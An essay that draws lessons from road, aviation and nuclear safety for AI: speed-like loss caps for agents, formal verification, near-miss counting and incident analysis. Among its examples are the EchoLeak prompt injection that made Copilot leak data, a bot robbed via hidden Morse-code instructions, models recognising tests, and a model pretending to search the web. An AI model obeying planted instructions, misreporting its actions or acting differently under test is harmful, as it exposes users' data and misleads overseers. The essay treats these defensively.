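The pedestrian limit depends on how the risk of death rises with speed. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, restate the curve that they published in 2009. They had fitted it to 490 German crashes in which the front of a car hit someone aged 15 or over, 36 of whom died. For an impact speed of v km/h,

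risk of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v))

This gives a pedestrian fatality risk of 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 57% at 80 km/h. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, found higher risks in American crashes. Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, also found higher risks after pooling studies from six countries.

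| Study | Data on deaths | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosén and Sander | 490 crashes, 1999–2007 | 52 km/h | 77 km/h | 101 km/h |
| Tefft | 422 crashes, 1994–1998 | 37 km/h | 68 km/h | 93 km/h |
| Hussain and colleagues | 15 studies | 37 km/h | 59 km/h | 80 km/h |

Older studies put a pedestrian's risk of dying in a 50 km/h collision between 40% and 90%. Rosén, Stigson and Sander found in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk* that every paper written before 2000 had used data with far too many severe and fatal cases. Investigators hear about nearly every death but miss many people with minor injuries.

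If a database contains every death but only one survivor in ten, the odds of death look ten times too high at every speed. On the German curve, the apparent risk would be 13% instead of 1.5% at 30 km/h and 48% instead of 8% at 50 km/h, so the curve would climb much too steeply at city speeds.

Researchers can correct this bias by weighting each case. In Tefft's sample, 16% of the pedestrians had died, compared with 8% of those struck nationally. He therefore let each death represent about 108 people and each case with minor or no injury about 265. Of the 20 studies that Hussain and colleagues included, only five had used weights and some covered only injuries, so the pooled curve is probably still too high.

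The case for slow streets still holds after the correction, since the risk of death on the German curve is more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30. The correction strengthened the case for better brakes. The old curves implied that almost nobody survived an impact above 60 km/h, so braking from 80 to 60 seemed to achieve little. On the newer curve, it cuts the risk of death from 57% to 18%.

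### What happened on the roads

Swedish road deaths fell from 541 to 270 in about two decades, according to Econlife (2018). This before-and-after count has no comparison group, and cars were becoming safer everywhere. American deaths fell by 22% between 1995 and 2014 without a policy like Sweden's Vision Zero. Sweden's larger drop suggests that it did something right, but doesn't show how much was due to Vision Zero. The Swedish transport agency's own review, Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality*, acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how many lives the policy has saved.

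Studies of particular designs provide better evidence. Roundabouts slow drivers down and make collisions glancing rather than side-on. Richard Retting, Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues (2001) studied 24 American junctions that had replaced stop signs or traffic lights with roundabouts. Total crashes fell by 38% and crashes with injuries by 76%. Authorities often rebuild a junction after a few unusually bad years, so its record would probably have improved anyway. The researchers allowed for this by combining each junction's record with the number of crashes expected at similar junctions.

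Sweden also put barriers down the middle of many rural roads, where an extra lane alternates between the two directions for overtaking. Anna Vadeby (2016) compared crashes before and after the change on narrower roads of this type, allowing for the trend on other roads. Deaths and serious injuries fell by about 50%, while injury crashes of all kinds fell by about 21%. We would expect this pattern because a barrier makes drifting out of lane less dangerous but doesn't stop drivers from doing it.

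Planetizen (2020) reports the criticism that Sweden's Vision Zero policy has centred on cars and made their occupants safer at the expense of people walking and cycling. It also points out that several Vision Zero plans leave out reducing traffic. Doing so would correspond to the first two strategies on Haddon's list.

### The limits also came from data

Designing for tolerance still requires a record of harm. De Haven needed cases of people who had fallen from buildings, and Rosén and Sander needed data on 36 deaths. But measurements of what a chest can withstand stay useful for decades, because human bodies change much more slowly than cars do.

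But the population changes. Tefft found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 miles an hour had about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35. A speed limit chosen for the average adult will therefore protect fewer people as a country ages.

Changes in vehicles matter too, because the speed at which a crash exceeds the force a body can withstand depends on the vehicle. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) describes a study of 202 recent American crashes. At 35 miles an hour, a typical car had a 52% chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian, and a typical pickup, whose front is 13 inches higher, had a 91% chance. One common benchmark for a safe speed is a 10% risk of serious injury, which the study put at about 15 miles an hour, below even Sweden's 30 km/h (about 19 mph). A speed limit based on German cars can therefore be out of date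 on a street full of pickups.

### Is zero worth the price?

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised the best-known objection in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). He argued that eliminating traffic deaths makes sense as part of a general aim of minimising deaths, but that the general aim has unacceptable results. While donor organs are scarce, it would justify a "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a healthy person chosen at random to save several patients. He also warned that spending enough to eliminate one cause of death could leave less for preventing others, so that more people die in total.

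The lottery argument is weak against the Swedish policy because a duty not to build roads that kill people does not imply a duty to kill one person to save five. According to the Institute of Transport Economics, Norway adopted its own Vision Zero in 2001 partly because it considered any other goal morally unacceptable. One can hold that view without accepting every means of minimising deaths.

The argument about money is much stronger. Suppose a city lowers the limit on a two-kilometre street from 50 to 30 km/h, and 10,000 drivers a day each lose 1.6 minutes. That adds up to about 97,000 hours a year, or $1.9 million at $20 an hour. At $13 million per death prevented, which is close to the figure the US transport department uses, the change pays for itself if it prevents one death every seven years, ignoring injuries. It might well do that on a busy shopping street, but probably not on a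 quiet one.

But the answer depends on the $13 million. In *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* (2019), Elvik himself concluded that researchers have not found credible monetary values for life and limb, so cost-benefit analysis cannot show when a society has struck the right balance. In another paper, he found that analysts can at best give a range likely to contain the best use of safety measures. This partly supports the defenders of Vision Zero, since their opponents cannot calculate the right number of deaths either. But a city with a limited budget still has to decide which street to rebuild first.

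### Speed limits for AI agents

For an AI agent, a comparable limit would cap how much it can do before a person checks. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The bank caps each payment at $500 and allows ten an hour, and an employee reviews the payments every eight hours. Then

largest loss before a review = $500 × 10 × 8 = $40,000

This holds whether the attacker uses a forged invoice, a hidden instruction or Morse code, as in the reported theft of $200,000 from a trading bot. The company needs to know how much it could lose and still pay its staff, not how often attacks happen. That amount changes more slowly than attack methods do. If the company could survive a loss of only $10,000, it could review payments every two hours.

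American stock exchanges already use a limit of this kind. They halt trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7%, whatever the cause.

Limiting a model's permissions can work the same way. The model that submitted real American visa forms during a test could not have done so from a computer with no internet connection, whatever its objective. Britain's NCSC found that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. This also suggests that some defences work against methods their designers did not foresee.

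These limits fail if the agent can change them, so the bank, not the agent, should enforce them. Agents also pose a problem that roads don't, because a trick that works on one company's agent may work on every copy of it. If 10,000 companies have the same agent and the same limits, an attacker could take up to $400 million before anyone reviews the payments. The bank therefore needs a limit on the total across all customers as well as on each one.

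Elvik's question about cost applies here too. A $500 cap also stops legitimate payments of $600, which somebody then has to approve. If the cap is so low that an employee must approve hundreds of payments a day, he will probably start clicking "yes" without reading them.

### Proofs that cover every input

A payment cap reduces the damage from an attack, but for some software flaws, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks. Many attacks work by sending a program an unusual input that makes it read or write the wrong part of its memory. Developers look for such flaws by fuzzing, or running the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. But they can't try every possible input, because the number of possible files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

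In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to turn existing fuzz tests into proofs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Each test became a precise statement, such as that the compiled program will finish without a crash or memory error on any input below 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs from 123 open-source libraries and took a few weeks. By comparison, experts needed 20 person-years to verify the seL4 operating system kernel.

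OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files.

Within its assumptions, such a proof holds against any attacker, including one with a better AI model than any available today. But the proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time, in a simplified model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, and only the parts of each library that the tests reach. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete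 run of a Linux program on x86.

A proof also doesn't cover a requirement that nobody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right statement to prove and the right model of the computer. For example, a cryptographic library with formally verified code produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component it depended on, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a consultancy that criticised the library's makers. A week later, one of the makers, Bhargavan (2026), wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that they had begun revising their documentation to state more clearly what they had verified and what they had assumed.

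Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs cheap enough, security may no longer depend on racing to fix the next flaw. Galois works on verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious and recommends lower-risk projects on widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, alongside other defences that can cover larger programs.

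Frequent updates still matter, because a proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next. But a developer can try to prove the new version safe before releasing it, whereas measuring its harm rate means waiting for new harm. Nobody can prove a chatbot's medical advice safe in this way, because there is no precise definition of a dangerous answer.

### A Haddon matrix for voice-clone fraud

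In a hypothetical case, a man gets a call in what sounds like his daughter's voice. The caller says she has had an accident and needs £6,000 at once, and he sends it. Haddon's grid for crashes also works here, with the call and payment in place of the collision. Each cell pairs a cause with a possible countermeasure.

| Phase | Person | Voice tool | Banks, phone companies and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
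| Before the call | He doesn't know that software can copy a voice. The family could agree on a password. | The tool copies any voice from a short clip. Its developer could require the speaker's consent. | The caller shows a false number. Phone companies could block such calls. |
| Call and payment | He panics. He could hang up and ring his daughter's usual number. | The voice sounds real. An app could warn him that it may be artificial. | The bank pays a new recipient within seconds. It could hold large first payments for a day. |
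| After the payment | He is ashamed and tells nobody for a week. A helpline could encourage people to report at once. | Nobody can tell who made the clone. The developer could keep records for the police. | The thieves move the money on. Banks could freeze it and refund him. |

The countermeasures in the "voice tool" column will probably go out of date first. A detection app has to keep up with each new generation of voices, and fraudsters can avoid consent checks and record-keeping by running an open-weight tool on their own computers. The family password works against any cloned voice, but only if a frightened man remembers to ask for it. The bank's hold, like a collapsible steering column, depends much less on what he does in the moment.

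In Haddon's terms, the voice resembles the car and the money resembles the energy. A limit on the money works whether the thieves use a voice clone, an impressionist or a text message. Suppose the bank lets the man send new recipients only £500 in total on the first day. If he speaks to his daughter that evening, he loses at most £500 instead of £6,000. The limit has to apply to the total, because otherwise the thieves could ask for twelve payments of £500.

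The hold works against this fraud because the thieves depend on urgency. It would do little for someone whom a fake investment adviser has spent months winning over, because the victim would still want to pay the next day. Some thieves would probably switch to slower scams, so the bank would also need to track its customers' total fraud losses.

### Harms with no known limit

Engineers can measure energy in joules and banks can measure losses in pounds, but nobody has a comparable unit for persuasion or emotional dependence. Time spent talking to a chatbot is easy to measure but a poor substitute, because an hour with a new model may influence someone more than an hour with an old one, and an hour that comforts one lonely person may isolate another.

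A developer could look for a safe daily limit on chatbot use by randomly assigning volunteers to different limits and comparing their wellbeing after several months. This would give better evidence than comparing heavy and light users, because lonely people may choose to use chatbots more. But the result would apply to one model and one group of people, and the developer might replace the model before the study ended.

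There may also be no safe amount of time to spend with a chatbot. Doctors can measure the lead in a child's blood precisely, yet health agencies still know of no safe level. Within the first five minutes, a chatbot could persuade someone to stop taking essential medication, and a time limit would not prevent that.

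## What can be learned from near misses and single incidents?

Road engineers can design for the force a human chest can withstand, but AI developers have no such limit for how much flattery or bad advice a person can take without harm. To act before many people are hurt, developers can count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. They can also study a single incident closely enough to find its cause.

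### Close calls on the road

A junction with one serious crash every three years would take decades to produce a useful crash rate. In the late 1960s, researchers at General Motors began counting conflicts instead, meaning moments when a driver had to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Later researchers also measured how close each encounter came:

time to collision = distance between the vehicles ÷ closing speed

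Two cars 15 metres apart and closing at 10 metres a second will collide in 1.5 seconds unless somebody acts.

To estimate crashes from conflicts, researchers need to know how many conflicts of a given kind occur for each crash. William Glauz, Karin Bauer and Donald Migletz (1985) worked out these ratios at 46 junctions around Kansas City. For certain types of collision, conflict counts predicted average crash rates nearly as accurately as past crashes did, and counting conflicts takes days rather than the years needed to build up crash records.

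Some newer studies estimate crash rates from near misses alone. Suppose a camera at a junction records 1,000 encounters a month with less than 2 seconds to spare, 100 with less than 1.5 and 10 with less than 1. The number falls by nine tenths with each half second less to spare. If this pattern continues, there will be one encounter a month with less than half a second to spare and 0.1 with none, or about one crash every ten months. The estimate is right only if the pattern holds for the last half second too. If drivers who come that close nearly always brake hard enough, the true rate is lower.

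A robotaxi's sensors record every close encounter, so its operator could repeat this calculation for each software release. Outsiders mostly lack the data to do this, because NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses.

### Pilots and the Boeing 757

The confidential reports that NASA collects from pilots are less suitable for calculating rates, because pilots choose what to report. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, explains that some are terse notes about flying at the wrong altitude, apparently filed only because reporting protects the pilot from punishment. Others describe dangers in detail even though the pilot broke no rule. So the number of reports may rise because pilots are more worried about penalties, even if flying is no more dangerous.

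The reports are more useful for finding patterns. NASA's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. A single airline might have dismissed its few cases as isolated events. But their warning did not reach the right officials at the aviation regulator, and nobody fixed the problem until the turbulence had caused several accidents.

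### How close did a reactor come?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates how close each serious equipment failure came to damaging a reactor core. Several defences have to fail before that happens, so its analysts multiply a chain of probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier failures have already occurred. An invented chain for a plant that has lost its outside power supply might look like this:

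| Failure | Probability, given the failures above |
|---|---|
| The first emergency generator does not start | 3% |
| The second does not start either | 10% |
| The steam-driven cooling pump fails | 5% |
| Nobody restores power in time | 20% |

The probability of core damage is 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. If the first generator was already broken when the power failed, its probability of failure is 1 instead of 0.03, and the probability of core damage rises to 1 in 1,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls events at or above that level significant, and one of its reviews lists the discovery of several faults at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 as the most recent.

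The second generator has a higher probability of failure than the first because the two may share a faulty part or a careless mechanic. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent would use 3% for both and underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three.

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts screened 165 event reports from 2024 and examined 24 in detail. They identified ten precursors that year, including one for which no event report existed. A fault usually counts as a precursor if it adds at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk. On average, those two were nearly 70 times as serious as the others, so a count of near misses would be a poor measure of the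 danger.

Reactors suit this method because they change slowly. Hunter found no new ways for components to fail over the decade, so analysts could keep using old data on how often generators fail to start.

### When near misses have different causes

Near misses help predict harm only if the two share causes. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would also reduce the deaths at the top. Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele objected that nobody could check Heinrich's original records and that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones.

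BP's refinery in Texas City exploded in 2005 and killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were under control. Many such injuries are slips and falls, and the measures that prevent them, such as handrails, can't stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid, which is how the disaster began.

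A chatbot developer could wrongly assume that reducing the total number of errors also reduces the risk of serious harm. Suppose 900 of the chatbot's 1,000 recorded errors are wrong dates and 100 are wrong drug doses. Fixing the dates would cut errors by 90% but would not make a fatal overdose less likely.

Organisations can also ignore near misses that matter. A study by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, as described by Georgetown University, found that airlines learned from near misses only in recognised categories that had already caused accidents. This habit would be especially harmful for AI, where many kinds of failure are new. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses.

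### Learning from one event

As flying becomes safer, airlines have fewer accidents to learn from. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) therefore recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story rather than a single data point. The idea comes from *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which describes two ways to learn from rare events. An organisation can record more details of an event and consider several explanations for it. It can also simulate events that never happened, for example by working out how a near miss might have ended.

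In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona became the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that its software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at her phone, and Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a later study that identified 24 sources of risk from reports on this one crash. Such detail is rare for AI incidents. After the AI Incident Database started recording public responses from the companies involved, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

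A single case can also mislead. Suppose investigators examine 40 features of the day of an accident, each unusual one day in twenty. On average, two of them would be unusual even on a day when nothing went wrong. Aviation analysts reduce this problem by searching past reports for near misses under similar conditions. Without such a check, an organisation may prepare only for a repeat of its last accident. For example, the owner of a trading bot might block Morse code but still let the bot transfer $200,000.

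People may also disagree about the lesson. *The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* examines what four different actors learned after the ferry Estonia sank in 1994. It distinguishes valid lessons, which help to predict and control events, from reliable ones, which are shared and stable. Earlier theories left out conflict and politics, and assumed that organisations always want valid knowledge and will spread it. A developer being sued over an incident has a reason to prefer some explanations to others.

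### What investigators of AI agents need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors include its task, its tools and the information it receives. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term "cognitive" does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

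Researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but outsiders still can't tell exactly why the attack worked.

| Type of cause | What outsiders can infer | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's filters missed the instructions and the outgoing data | Documentation of the filters and of later changes |
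| Contextual | Copilot could read an email from an attacker | The email and a log of everything Copilot read and did |
| Cognitive | Copilot did not recognise the commands as malicious, or recognised them and obeyed | The model's written reasoning |

The two possibilities in the last row need different fixes. The model's written reasoning might show which one occurred, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues also want records of each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after the incident.

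Developers may delete these records before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. Some incidents take many months to come to light, and a legal right to see the logs doesn't help if the developer has already deleted them.

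With good records, investigators can rerun an AI incident, which is impossible with a car crash. Suppose the same model leaks data in 60 of 1,000 runs with the malicious email, and in none of another 1,000 runs with the hidden instructions removed. The comparison clearly shows that the instructions are a cause. Such tests require the exact model version and settings, so developers would have to keep retired models available for investigators.

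### Do safety tests cover what goes wrong?

Developers also look for failures before release, mostly by giving a model difficult prompts and grading its answers. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* that such tests miss most of the ways AI harms children. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents and assigned each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
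|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| A technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so no age check on its users would have protected them.

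Jiao and colleagues did not run any benchmarks, so the study does not establish how many of the systems would have passed one. Their categories may understate what tests could catch. For example, they count Snapchat's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as a deployment failure, but a developer could have tested for that by telling the model the user's age. The two people coding each case agreed only moderately on causes, and news reports cover dramatic events more than slow ones such as growing dependence. The study is still good evidence that many reported harms depend on things that a test of single answers leaves out.

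Existing benchmarks also give conflicting results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five of them on 13 open models. The safest and least safe models ranked the same across benchmarks, but the ranking of fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose, depended heavily on the benchmark. Results were more consistent for fraud and adult content than for privacy or hate.

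*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that the prompts in two popular benchmarks differ measurably from 9,089 real user queries. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but no large public collection of attacks exists to compare them with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to sound warmer. These models made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, but scored about as well on benchmarks.

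### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has tried a more realistic test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. They counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it would occur after release, then checked the forecasts against real use. The study covers four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

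When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This may be partly because models can often recognise a test. When the researchers asked a model to spot tests, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional ones and mistook only about 5% of real conversations for tests.

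The simulation also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator. It predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove.

They had also expected the simulation to beat a much simpler forecast, that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it did not do so on average. Nine of the 20 rates they tracked had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate for eight of the other 11. A harm rate from the previous model can therefore still be useful, and a simulation can help to identify which rates are out of date. Rates often changed more during a model's time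 in service than between one model and the next, so the release of a new model is an unreliable sign that old data is out of date. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while they were in service.

These results come from one company's closely related models, and they concern misbehaviour, not injury. Simulations are also unlikely to reveal rare disasters, because a million simulated conversations will probably not include a failure that occurs once in ten million.

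### Which lessons outlast the model?

Causes that lie outside the model are the most likely to remain when the model changes. Copilot could read messages from strangers, see private files and send data out. Any later assistant with the same access could leak data in the same way. Similarly, a rule that a person must check the image before armed police respond would help whichever detector a school buys. Some lessons about training also last, since a developer that rewards any future model for pleasing users should expect flattery again.

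The probabilities do not last as well, but a chain like the one for reactors shows which of them to measure again. Suppose a company's assistant receives 20 emails a month with hidden instructions and obeys 5% of them, and a filter misses 10% of the resulting leaks:

20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 leaks a month, or one every ten months

If the company changes only the model, only the 5% should need replacing. The company can measure the new figure in an afternoon, without waiting for a leak, by sending the new model 1,000 test emails. If the model obeys ten of them, the estimated leak rate falls to one in about four years.

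The calculated risk could be too low if the links are not independent. Instructions that fool the new model may also be more likely to get past the filter, so the company should test the model and filter together. If the new assistant can also make payments, the company needs a second chain for stolen money, which it cannot build from the old record of leaks.
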